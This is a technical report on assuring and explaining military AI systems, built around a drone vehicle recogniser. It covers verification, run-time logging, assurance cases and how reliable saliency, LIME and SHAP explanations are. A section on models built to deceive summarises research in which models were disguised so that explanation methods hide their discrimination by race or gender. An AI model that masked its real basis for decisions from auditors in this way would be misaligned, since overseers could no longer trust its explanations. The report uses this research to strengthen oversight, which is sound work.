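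Teams must keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification. If they split one collection into three, they should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This check guards against an unlucky split, but it doesn't reveal whether the model has learned a shortcut. If the tanks in the full collection have snow behind them, so will the tanks in all three parts, and a recogniser that detects snow instead of tanks will still pass. The ministry also recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible, which is more likely to expose the error.

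Computer-generated pictures can fill gaps in training data, but the ministry calls for careful checks from the AI's perspective, because AI may respond to different features from those a person notices. For example, a network trained on computer-generated pictures of tanks and photographs of lorries might learn to recognise traces of the image software rather than the tanks.

Ministries can require a record of where the supplier's team looked for misleading cues in the data and which conditions the data leave out. No supplier can prove that its data contain no misleading cues or list every input the system might meet, and the ministry accepts that nobody is likely to foresee every input outside the intended design.

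### Training

Training produces a file of weights that reflects all these decisions, and the developers are the first people who can examine it. They need to know which cues the network uses so that they can correct it. The assurer and anyone who might reuse the model need to know its limits. The Ministry of Defence requires every model for real-world use to come with a statement of its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. It only recommends interpretability and understandable measures of uncertainty.

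A training log can show which version of the data and code produced the model, which settings were used, and what the developers changed after each failure. Ideally, another team could repeat the process. The European Defence Agency defines reproducibility as getting the same or similar results from the same inputs and engineering process, but doesn't specify what counts as "similar". The criteria should cover more than accuracy, because a retrained recogniser could score almost the same as the old one while relying on different inputs, as with the two ventilator networks. The old explanations would then no longer apply.

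The record is often incomplete because developers rarely train a network from scratch. They adapt one that someone else trained on general images, commonly leaving its early layers unchanged. EASA lets applicants rely on existing explanations of the original network but expects them to add to these for the adapted one. If the documents for a commercial model are inadequate, applicants must meet the objective in another way. The British ministry requires suppliers to document the provenance of all training data, which may be very hard for a network that another company trained on pictures from the internet.

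EASA also distinguishes between using a model in a new place and using it for a new task. If a model approved for one airport needs approval for another, the applicant must revisit its methods of explanation but can keep its list of who needs which explanations. If the applicant adapts an aircraft detector to find drones, it must reconsider that list too. By analogy, an army that took the vehicle recogniser from farmland to desert would need new evidence about the cues it relies on, while an army that used it to choose targets would have to start again by asking who needs an explanation.

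Contracts determine whether any of this is possible after delivery. The ministry advises buyers to consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model, and to settle who owns them. A force that receives only the weights can test the recogniser and find that it fails in snow, but cannot look through the training pictures to find out why.

Nobody can reasonably demand a reason for the final value of each weight or a guarantee that the network has learned the intended concept. EASA's hope that explanations will help show that a network has no unintended behaviours is therefore its hardest aim to meet. Developers can search for such behaviours and report what they find, but if they find none, they may simply have looked in the wrong places.

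### Scoring an explanation by the questions it answers

People who write requirements also need a way to measure explanations. The European Defence Agency proposes estimating how explainable a piece of information is by how relevant it is to answering a set of questions chosen in advance. This method suits requirements set by audience, because each audience can have its own questions.

A single explainability score for the recogniser would hide how much an explanation's usefulness depends on the question and the audience. An operator might ask why the recogniser chose this label, what else the vehicle could be and how often such labels are wrong at dusk. A picture with the turret highlighted helps with the first question and perhaps the second, but not the third. A table of error rates by time of day answers only the third. That table would be much more useful to a legal reviewer, who asks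 mostly about conditions and error rates.

A relevant explanation can still be false. For example, "The turret raised the tank score" is a relevant answer to the operator's first question even if the network was responding to snow. A supplier could score well with fluent but mistaken explanations, so a ministry that adopts the measure needs a separate check that the answers are correct. The agency lists no measure for observability, which it defines as how well people can infer a system's internal states from its outputs.

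### Three requirements in place of one

The demand "the recogniser shall be explainable" could become the three requirements below. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would set them according to the harm an error could cause.

| Audience | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Assurer | The label shall depend on the vehicle, not on its surroundings. | Testers replace the background in 1,000 pictures, for example snow with grass. The label changes in no more than 20. |
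| Legal reviewer | The documents shall show where forces may use the recogniser and how often it mistakes ambulances for military vehicles there. | Three lawyers from outside the project answer 20 set questions in one day from the documents alone. Each gets at least 18 right and cites a record for every answer. |
| Operator | The display shall help a trained operator decide whether to accept a label. | Thirty operators judge recorded frames for five seconds each, some with the full display and some with only the picture and label. With the full display they reject at least 80 per cent of wrong labels, more than without it, and accept at least 90 per cent of correct ones. |

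A network that had learned to detect snow would probably fail the assurer's test, whether or not anyone could explain its calculation. The test has gaps, however. A network may react to the seams that editing leaves in a picture, and the test would not reveal a misleading cue on the vehicle itself, such as white winter paint.

The lawyers' test applies the European Defence Agency's idea of set questions but checks the answers against the records. Some of the questions should be about untested conditions, to check that lawyers understand the documents well enough to answer "unknown" and are not misled into citing a reassuring figure from them.

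For operators, the comparison matters more than the 80 per cent figure. If operators do equally well with the picture and label alone, the added explanation has no demonstrated value and takes up attention, so the ministry can leave it out. This applies EASA's principle that an explanation is relevant only if the user can use it to judge a decision.

All three tests measure what people can do or how the recogniser behaves. None requires a true account of why the recogniser produced a particular label, which an accident investigator wants. Requirements for investigators could cover stored frames and software that reproduces the label exactly. They could also cover the cause of the label, but only if someone had first shown that the method for finding causes accurately reflects how the network works.

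## Requirements from verification to withdrawal, and the assurance case

After training, the recogniser goes to people who did not build it. A verification team judges whether it works, engineers fit it to the drone, lawyers and officials decide whether forces may use it, and operators rely on its labels. Each group needs a different account of the model, and each account is valid only while certain facts stay the same. A good requirement also states which changes would invalidate the account.

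### Independent verification

The Ministry of Defence expects a separate team, using its own data, to verify the model. The team must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and show that the model behaves safely when an input falls outside it. For the recogniser, the team must therefore test pictures taken from 490 and 510 metres, in the last minutes of daylight, and in places such as towns, where the safe answer is "unknown".

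The verifiers need the developers' account of which cues the network seems to rely on, to help them choose hard test cases. They also need a way to show that they have tested enough. One measure the ministry suggests is how much of the model's internal structure the tests exercised. In conventional software, engineers can use this measure to find lines of code that never ran. It is much less informative for a neural network, because the network uses nearly every weight on every picture.

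A verification result applies only to the version of the weights that was tested. It also loses value if the developers learn too much from it. Suppose the recogniser fails, the developers retrain it, and the verifiers test it again on the same 5,000 pictures. After ten such rounds, the developers have in effect tuned the network to those pictures, even if they never saw them, and the verifiers need new pictures.

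### Explanation methods as a search for weaknesses

Verifiers can also use explanation methods to decide where to probe a model for failures. In *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022), Dstl asked researchers to adapt such methods to find the kinds of input that a machine-vision network is likely to get wrong. Engineers could then write rules to guard against those inputs, whether they came from an enemy or arose by accident.

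Dstl wanted the work to cover at least one object-detection network and one image-segmentation network. It asked for physical cameras on at least one commercial robot, proper controls and null hypotheses, and a report by March 2023 that included failed approaches. The document describes the task and contains no results.

Testers might apply the method to the vehicle recogniser by taking 500 correctly labelled pictures of tanks and mapping which pixels raised the "tank" score in each. If many of the maps highlight the road wheels, the testers hide the wheels in every picture, as long grass would, and run the network again. If 300 labels change, they have found a weakness, and the developers can add pictures of tanks in long grass to the training data. If almost none change, the maps were misleading, and the only loss is the time spent on the test.

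Explanations are easier to use safely in testing than on an operator's screen, because a tester can check every suggestion by experiment, while an operator has only seconds and no means of checking. But the experiments cannot reveal a weakness that the maps miss, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the network is sound.

### Integration, legal review and acceptance

The network deployed on the drone may differ from the one the verifiers tested. To fit it on the drone's small processor, engineers may round each weight to one of 256 values. This usually changes few labels, but developers' explanations of the original network may not hold for the rounded one. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse and mitigate any difference between the test environment and the final system, including its hardware and inputs. Repeating the tests on the drone itself provides the best evidence,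 but that evidence is no longer valid if the processor or camera is replaced.

Integration also connects the network to people and other programs. Where AI advises an operator, the ministry recommends identifying the operator's other sources of information, which shows how much influence the AI has. Unlike an operator who can see the vehicle, an officer who receives only a ranked list of vehicles has no other source, and needs to know that the ranking depends on a network's labels and how often those labels are wrong. Testers can feed known errors into the linked programs and count how many reach the commander uncorrected, but the count is valid only until someone changes one of the programs.

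Teams must take legal advice at the start of a project and at any relevant later stage. They must also tell the people concerned about any controls that keep the system's use lawful. By acceptance, the legal reviewer can assess the intended use against measured error rates. The approval lapses if forces change the use, for example by using a label to cue a weapon.

The person who accepts the system may have little contact with its engineering. The ministry sets the level of approval according to ethical risk. A command can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks need approval from a body that oversees the whole of defence, and severe or critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. These officials need a short account of what could go wrong, how likely it is and what is unknown.

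The rating covers residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team rates the recogniser as a moderate risk because it expects operators to catch most wrong labels. If trials then show that operators accept nearly all of them, the rating was too low and the wrong person approved the system.

### Operation and run-time logging

Once the recogniser is in service, commanders need to know whether it is still operating within its approved conditions and performing as well as it did in the tests. The ministry requires teams to monitor both, and recommends extra checks by an expert when the output supports an important or risky decision.

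Monitoring accuracy is hard because the force rarely learns what a distant vehicle really was. It can have analysts review a sample of frames and watch for indirect signs. If the share of "unknown" labels rises from 4 to 11 per cent in a week, something has changed, but analysts cannot tell what from the figure alone.

ETSI's approach to this stage is what it calls run-time explicability, a service built into the system that collects and preserves evidence about an action so that people can later judge whether the action was valid at the time. The service depends on the documents on purpose and data sources that ETSI requires before deployment.

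Under ETSI's 2025 specification, the documentation must identify which events the system logs, and each record must contain enough to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends that the record include

- the time, and the clock it came from
- the versions of the software involved
- the hardware involved
- the data involved and where they came from.

ETSI also wants the record to make clear who is liable for resolving the consequences. The list is fairly new, since ETSI's 2023 report on the subject did not include it.

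To reconstruct one of the recogniser's labels, engineers would need the exact frame the network received, after cropping and resizing, because ordinary picture compression alters pixels and might change the label. They would also need the exact file of weights, which they can identify by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The other items they would need are the threshold for showing "unknown", the scores for all the labels, and the type of processor, since processors can round numbers differently. To reconstruct the decision as well, they would need to know what the screen displayed and what the operator did.

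ETSI warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a system. An uncompressed frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 6.2 megabytes, so an hour's flight at ten frames a second produces about 224 gigabytes. If the drone keeps only the frames that produced the 200 labels the operator reported, it needs about 1.2 gigabytes, but the log then leaves out any ambulance that the recogniser missed and nobody reported.

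### After an incident

A complete log lets investigators reproduce the output, but they may still be unable to determine why the network produced it. Suppose the log shows that at 14:07 version 3.2 labelled an ambulance as an armoured carrier, with a confidence of 91 per cent, and that the operator accepted the label after two seconds. Engineers load the same frame and weights and get the same label. They have ruled out a corrupted file, a wrong version and an operator who misread the screen. They still do not know whether the network responded to the ambulance's shape, the mud on its side or the military lorry parked behind it.

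ETSI's stated goal is to make the rationale of a decision clear, but no item on its list is a rationale. If the system uses written rules, investigators can work out the rationale from the log and the program together. If it uses a neural network, they have to edit the stored frame, removing first the mud and then the lorry, and see which change corrects the label. They then need to test other frames to find out whether the same thing would happen with other ambulances.

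When the cause of a failure lies outside the network, investigators may be able to find it from the log alone. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) recounts an allegation that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If that account is right, investigators would learn more from a record of the data's source and age than from any analysis of the algorithm.

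Investigators lose evidence they need if someone has overwritten the frame, deleted the old weights or replaced the processor with one that gives different scores. The force should preserve all three as soon as anyone reports an incident.

### Retraining and withdrawal

After an incident, developers will probably retrain the network. The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. Operators need to know what has changed, and assurers need to know whether the earlier explanations still hold.

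An overall score can hide changes in which errors a network makes. Suppose the old version makes 200 errors on 10,000 pictures and the new one makes 180. If 90 of those 180 are on pictures that the old version labelled correctly, operators will face 90 unfamiliar errors even though the network is better on average. The team should compare the versions picture by picture and repeat its tests of which cues matter before treating any explanation based on the old weights as valid for the new version.

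Withdrawal may be temporary, since the ministry requires a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds to be removed from use only until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Whoever decides on a withdrawal needs to know how far the fault extends. If engineers can show that the recogniser fails only on muddy ambulances, the force might restrict flights in wet weather instead of grounding every drone. Intelligence staff also need to know which past reports are suspect, and they can find them if each report records the version that produced it.

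The ministry applies its directive up to a system's disposal. Families, courts or parliamentary committees may ask about a strike years later, so the force should keep the weights, logs and data records, and a machine that can run the software, even after it disposes of the last drone.

### Models whose maker withholds the data or the weights

Much of this assumes that the ministry can open the files. A supplier may refuse access to protect its trade secrets, and an ally may have secrets to protect too. Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain gained access in August 2026 to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. A country at war may not want to reveal how it obtained each recording, which would make it hard to document the training data's provenance, as the ministry requires.

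For such cases, the Ministry of Defence recommends "alternative strategies for achieving sufficient understanding". It does not name any there, but several of its other rules suggest some. Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about the model's assumptions, errors and weaknesses. Suppliers that build on third-party software must make a compelling argument that the software has not undermined confidence in the result. Bought-in AI must meet the same standard as AI built for the ministry, so if a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's teams may have to set up their own extra assurance work.

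The table sets out what that extra work might be.

| What the maker withholds | What the buyer cannot do | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Look for misleading cues, or check that the test pictures were not in the training set | A cleared assessor searches the data at the supplier's site; the buyer tests on newly taken pictures |
| Weights | Use methods that trace the calculation, or rerun an incident without the supplier's help | Testers edit pictures and record how the labels change; a third party holds a copy of the weights for investigators |
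| Both, with the model on the supplier's server | Know that today's model is the one it tested | The contract forbids unannounced changes; the buyer submits the same 1,000 pictures every day and compares the scores |

A cleared assessor is probably the most useful of these. ETSI considers it reasonable to expect a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act to be fully open "at least to the assessors". The Act does not cover military systems, but the same arrangement would let a supplier disclose its secrets to assessors while keeping them from competitors.

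None of the substitutes is complete. Testers who can only submit pictures will find only the cues they think to try, so the assessor may miss the one that matters. The ministry accepts that the assurance process will leave too much risk in some applications, and it forbids the use of AI there.

### How to build an assurance case

By this point the evidence is scattered across test reports, legal advice, logs and contracts. An assurance case connects this evidence to a claim that somebody can accept or reject. Two methods show how to build such a case for a learned model.

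Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the first, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in 2021. It begins with a safety requirement for the whole system and works through six stages:

1. Define what the learned model contributes to safety, and where.
2. Turn the safety requirement into requirements that engineers can measure on the model, for both performance and robustness.
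3. Show that the data suit those requirements.
4. Show that the developers trained the model in a suitable way.
5. Verify the model independently.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the system.

For the recogniser, the safety requirement might be that the drone rarely reports an ambulance as a military vehicle. In the second stage, the team might translate this into a requirement that the model find 99 per cent of ambulances at least 40 pixels long, in rain as well as sunshine. In each stage, the team produces evidence and fills in a template argument. Together, the six arguments form the safety case for the model. No stage is dedicated to explanation, so a team with explanation evidence must decide which claim that evidence supports.

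AMLAS concentrates on safety and on the learned model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system, including its security, lawfulness and usefulness. The framework comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. Its top claim is that the system, within its defined scope and for as long as it exists, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

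Kapusta and colleagues want a single case because separate reviews can each pass an unsafe system. Security testers may check the software for familiar flaws while a safety board checks the mechanical parts, and neither group asks whether a doctored image could make a robot move dangerously. The team prepares the claims, gathers evidence until the people concerned accept the case, and then maintains the case. The team must plan this maintenance before fielding the system, and reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

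The framework sets no minimum level of performance. A system counts as assured once the relevant people are confident enough in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, so a lenient reviewer could accept a weak case. Recording doubts as well as evidence is therefore important. Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as one way to control some risks, since it may help users avoid certain accidents, and they warn that failures are harder to diagnose without it.

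### A short case for the vehicle recogniser

The top claim might be that, throughout its service, the recogniser helps operators report vehicles correctly without unacceptable risk to civilians, provided it is used in daylight over temperate farmland, below 500 metres and with the approved camera. Five sub-claims could support this claim. The figures are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
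|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** at the test sites, it mistakes no more than 1 ambulance in 100 for a military vehicle. | Independent verification at six sites in spring and summer | The developers tuned the network to the test pictures; the ambulances were unusually clean. |
| **Right cues:** its labels depend on the vehicle and not on the surroundings. | Background-swap test; maps of important pixels, checked by editing the pictures | The edits left visible seams; the maps do not match the calculation; the misleading cue is on the vehicle itself. |
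| **Operators:** they reject most wrong labels. | Trial with trained operators and recorded frames | Tired operators under fire accept more errors than rested ones in a trial. |
| **Same system:** the drones carry the network that the verifiers tested. | Hashes of the weights; repeat tests on the drone's processor | A supplier updates one program without telling anyone. |
| **Upkeep:** the force will notice and correct a decline. | Logs, weekly expert review, written rules for withdrawal | Nobody learns the truth about most vehicles; the enemy changes its camouflage. |

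Explanation evidence mainly supports the "right cues" sub-claim. The top claim covers all temperate farmland, but the verifiers visited only six sites. As in a weapons review, good evidence that the recogniser uses the right cues is a reason to expect similar results in places that nobody tested, though it does not make the recogniser any more accurate at the six sites.

Suppose a reviewer removes the pixel maps because nobody has shown that they are faithful. The background-swap test still provides evidence that the surroundings the testers swapped do not matter, but the case no longer has a way to find cues that nobody thought to test. The case might still support its top claim, but with more recorded doubt.

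If the swap test is also removed, no evidence shows that results from the six sites apply to the others. The accuracy result still holds, but it supports a claim only about places like those six in spring and summer, so the top claim fails as worded. The ministry could narrow the claim to that terrain and those seasons, or test at many more sites. It could also ask the risk owner to accept the wider use with the gap on record, but that use would then rest on the risk owner's decision and not on evidence.

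"Upkeep" becomes weaker too, because the rules for withdrawal have to be stricter when engineers cannot find the cause of an error.

Explanations are stronger evidence against an assurance case than for one. If testers confirm by experiment that snow produces the label "tank", they have refuted the "right cues" sub-claim, even if the supplier has submitted five hundred maps centred on turrets. Such maps can only make the sub-claim more likely.

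### Compliance so far

In its 2024 cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state". It told teams to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance if they could not yet meet a requirement. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described implementation as "at a formative stage". By then, seventeen defence organisations had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

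These officers oversee governance and submit annual statements backed by auditable evidence, but they are not responsible for assuring individual systems. The UK Ministry of Defence presents the report as a high-level overview of how mature its organisations are. An outsider can therefore learn from it that the Army has a responsible officer, but not whether a particular recogniser passed independent verification.

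Contracts are further behind. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that contracts did not yet set out in concrete terms the duties to monitor performance and to assure modified models. The ministry's standard intellectual property conditions were developed for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. Unless a team negotiates its own clauses, it may have no right to the files an investigator would need.

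CSIS also reports that the Defence AI Centre's template for describing a model is now in use across UK defence, and that a new AI Model Arena tests models in realistic missions and against hostile inputs. But the arena is still a pilot, and there is no defined route for using its results to monitor systems in service. Since April 2026, the ministry has sent AI purchases through a three-month fast lane, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take six and a half years on average. That leaves little time for a supplier to assemble a case like the one above unless it has already started.

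A freedom of information request revealed that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may not breach the directive, which exempts common office tools when their output carries little risk and makes users responsible for checking it. But without a central record, it is hard to tell whether staff judged that risk correctly.

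In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson were still urging the new British government to invest in mandatory testing and in openness about how it implements military AI. They warned that without these safeguards, rapid investment might undermine the security it is meant to provide.

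## Whether explanation methods report what a model did

Maps of important pixels count as evidence in an assurance case only if they are faithful to what the model did. Researchers have tested the common explanation methods for years, and the results vary with the method, the kind of data and the question being asked.

### How the main methods work

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to one label, such as "tank". An early version, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), measures importance using the gradient, which is how much the label's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

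The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. If a turret has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making it slightly brighter makes no difference, so the map leaves it dark. Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this by starting from a baseline such as a black picture, brightening it in steps until it matches the real one, and adding up each pixel's effect along the way. Guided backpropagation discards negative effects as the calculation passes back through the network. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last layer that still keeps a rough layout of the picture to produce a coarse heat map of regions.

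Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which imitates the network with a much simpler model that only has to be right near one input. For a picture, the program divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them and runs the network on each altered copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of the visible patches that comes close to the network's scores, by minimising

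sum over altered copies of closeness to the original × (network's score − weighted sum)²

while keeping the number of patches in the sum small. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of image patches cannot explain some behaviour. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the colour covers the whole picture. A network's score may also change too irregularly, even for pictures close to the original, for any weighted sum to fit, although the program can measure and report the misfit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines another weakness, which is that random sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain, so two runs on the same picture can give different weights.

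SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a base value, its average output when no inputs are known. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

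M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, f(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are known, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, with 0! = 1. The result is the average change in the model's output when input i is added, over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these shares have all three of the following properties: they add up to the full difference, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, because 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general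 way to do it. Programs therefore approximate the shares, often by assuming that inputs vary independently. For a picture of a tank, this assumption allows combinations such as a turret without a hull.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output, for example that the label would have been "lorry" if the vehicle had had no turret. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends finding the smallest such change. An engineer can check the explanation by running the model on the changed input. However, several counterfactuals can be true at once, and an input that one of them leaves out may still have been relevant. With images, the smallest change that alters a label is often noise too faint to see. The paper concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what a realistic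 image is.

These methods all relate outputs to inputs without describing the network's internal steps. Working out those steps is the aim of a separate field called mechanistic interpretability.

### Two models with the same scores

An explanation can be correct and still leave out what the user needs to know. For example, two models may each receive two cues, heat and outline, both of which are present. Model A outputs 1, meaning "tank", only if both cues are present, while Model B outputs 1 if at least one is. In the baseline, both cues are absent and both models output 0.

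To find the SHAP score for heat, a program adds heat first in one order and second in the other. In Model A, adding heat first changes nothing, but adding it after the outline changes the output from 0 to 1. In Model B the reverse happens:

Model A: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

Model B: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

The outline also scores 0.5 in both models. But if the heat disappears, Model A stops reporting a tank and Model B does not. Model A will miss a tank with a cold engine, and Model B will mistake a tractor with a hot engine for a tank. A commander needs to know which weakness the recogniser has, but cannot tell from the scores because they are identical.

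SHAP divides the total of 1 exactly as its formula requires, so its result is not a calculation error. Other methods give different results. For the two gradient methods in the table, each cue can take any value from 0 to 1. Model A's output is heat × outline, and Model B's is heat + outline − heat × outline. For LIME, each missing cue halves a sample's weight.

| Method | Model A (both cues needed) | Model B (either cue enough) |
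|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 for each cue | 0.5 for each cue |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 for each cue | 0.5 for each cue |
| Gradient | 1 for each cue | 0 for each cue |
| LIME | 0.67 for each cue | 0.33 for each cue |
| Smallest counterfactual | Remove either cue | Remove both cues |

The gradient separates the two models, but a reader could easily take its zeros to mean that Model B ignores both cues. The counterfactuals are the clearest, and they are easy to find here because two cues have only four combinations, whereas a picture with 50 patches has about a million billion.

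### Scrambling the network

An engineer could check a saliency map by comparing it with the pixels the network used, but usually nobody knows which pixels those are. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that does not need the right answer. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

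The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, did not change even when every weight was random. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The results for integrated gradients were mixed. Its ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But on the map for a picture of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so a person looking at it might have noticed nothing wrong.

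In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks were more than 95 per cent accurate on the training pictures and no better than chance on others. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that can trace outlines, such as that of a tank's turret, without using a trained model.

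*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these verdicts depend on the pictures and the task. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. A test on pictures of single objects may therefore be too harsh, since there is little else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. These methods include DeepLIFT, which McDermid and colleagues applied to the two ventilator networks.

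Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects as well as name them, which is close to what the drone's software does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image network designed to be interpretable, and found that HiT's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

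Passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favor, though. A method that turned a network's weights into random speckle would pass easily, because different weights would give different speckle. A ministry that wants to find faults in a network can use the test to rule out methods, but not to establish that the remaining ones highlight the right pixels.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most of them looked at the five to ten inputs each method ranked highest, and considered the methods to disagree if those inputs, their order or the direction of their effects differed.

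Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same rank in both lists. On pictures, agreement depended on whether the methods were compared by patch or by pixel. LIME and SHAP shared 95 per cent of their most important patches, but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, had almost no correlation (0.001, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

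Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The gradient and integrated gradients give different results for Models A and B, and both are correct. But engineers seldom have a principled way to choose between methods. Krishna and colleagues showed people with experience in the field conflicting explanations of the same output. In 86 per cent of their answers, these people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A supplier under pressure to pass an assurance review could choose whichever map looks best.

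Explanation methods can also agree with each other without being faithful to the model. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on Models A and B, but neither can distinguish the two models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. It is doubtful how much assurance a ministry would gain from this, because the methods might agree more without any of them becoming more faithful.

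### Models built to deceive

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to mislead the engineer. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption. It took models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants, and disguised each one so that it would still discriminate in real cases but its explanations would not reveal this.

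The disguise worked completely against LIME on two of the datasets, where LIME never ranked race as the most important input. On the German data, LIME failed to rank gender first in 91 per cent of test cases. The disguise was less effective against SHAP. In the simplest version of the experiment, SHAP failed to rank the decisive input first in between 84 and 100 per cent of cases, but in a more elaborate version the figures for race were only 67 and 71 per cent. The models disguised against SHAP also lost some of their bias, since they matched the original discriminating model on only 75 to 91 per cent of test cases.

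LIME and SHAP both rely on a model's response to artificially altered inputs, which may differ from its behaviour in real cases even when nobody intends to deceive. A vehicle recogniser was probably not trained on pictures of tanks with grey squares over them, so its response to one may reveal little about how it classifies an ordinary picture.

A much simpler check, comparing the scores of black and white defendants, would have exposed the discriminating models, because the scores differed almost completely. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had already argued that large statistical comparisons are probably better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions. For the recogniser, this means comparing error rates on new photographs of real vehicles with and without snow. A ministry that doubts its supplier should rely more on such photographs than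 on maps the supplier produced.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

The two-cue example is a simple case of a general limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which many people regard as a reason to trust them.

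Suppose a program's only input is the share of a picture covered by snow. It gives a "tank" score of 0.6 to a picture half covered in snow, and the same score to the baseline, a picture with no snow. Completeness then requires the attribution to snow to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The attribution is zero if the program ignores snow and always gives 0.6. It is also zero if the score falls to 0.2 when a quarter of the picture is covered and then climbs steeply, even though adding a little snow to the half-covered picture would then raise the score a good deal.

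Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any input and any pair of nearby behaviours an engineer might want to distinguish. Two models can behave differently around the picture in question and still receive the same score, because their behaviour elsewhere makes up the difference. The result limits any rule for judging a model from its attribution scores alone:

chance of clearing a model that ignores the cue ≤ 1 − chance of catching a model that uses it

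Both probabilities are for the worst-case models. A rule that is guaranteed to catch at least 90 per cent of models that use snow therefore cannot also be guaranteed to clear more than 10 per cent of models that do not. An engineer could get the same guarantees by ignoring the scores and rejecting nine in ten models at random.

The theorem applies only if the input varies continuously and the baseline includes values some way from the one under study. The kind of model must also be flexible enough to take almost any shape away from that point, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem does not hold for linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly. It also does not show that SHAP will be wrong about a particular trained network, since training might never produce the cases used in the proof.

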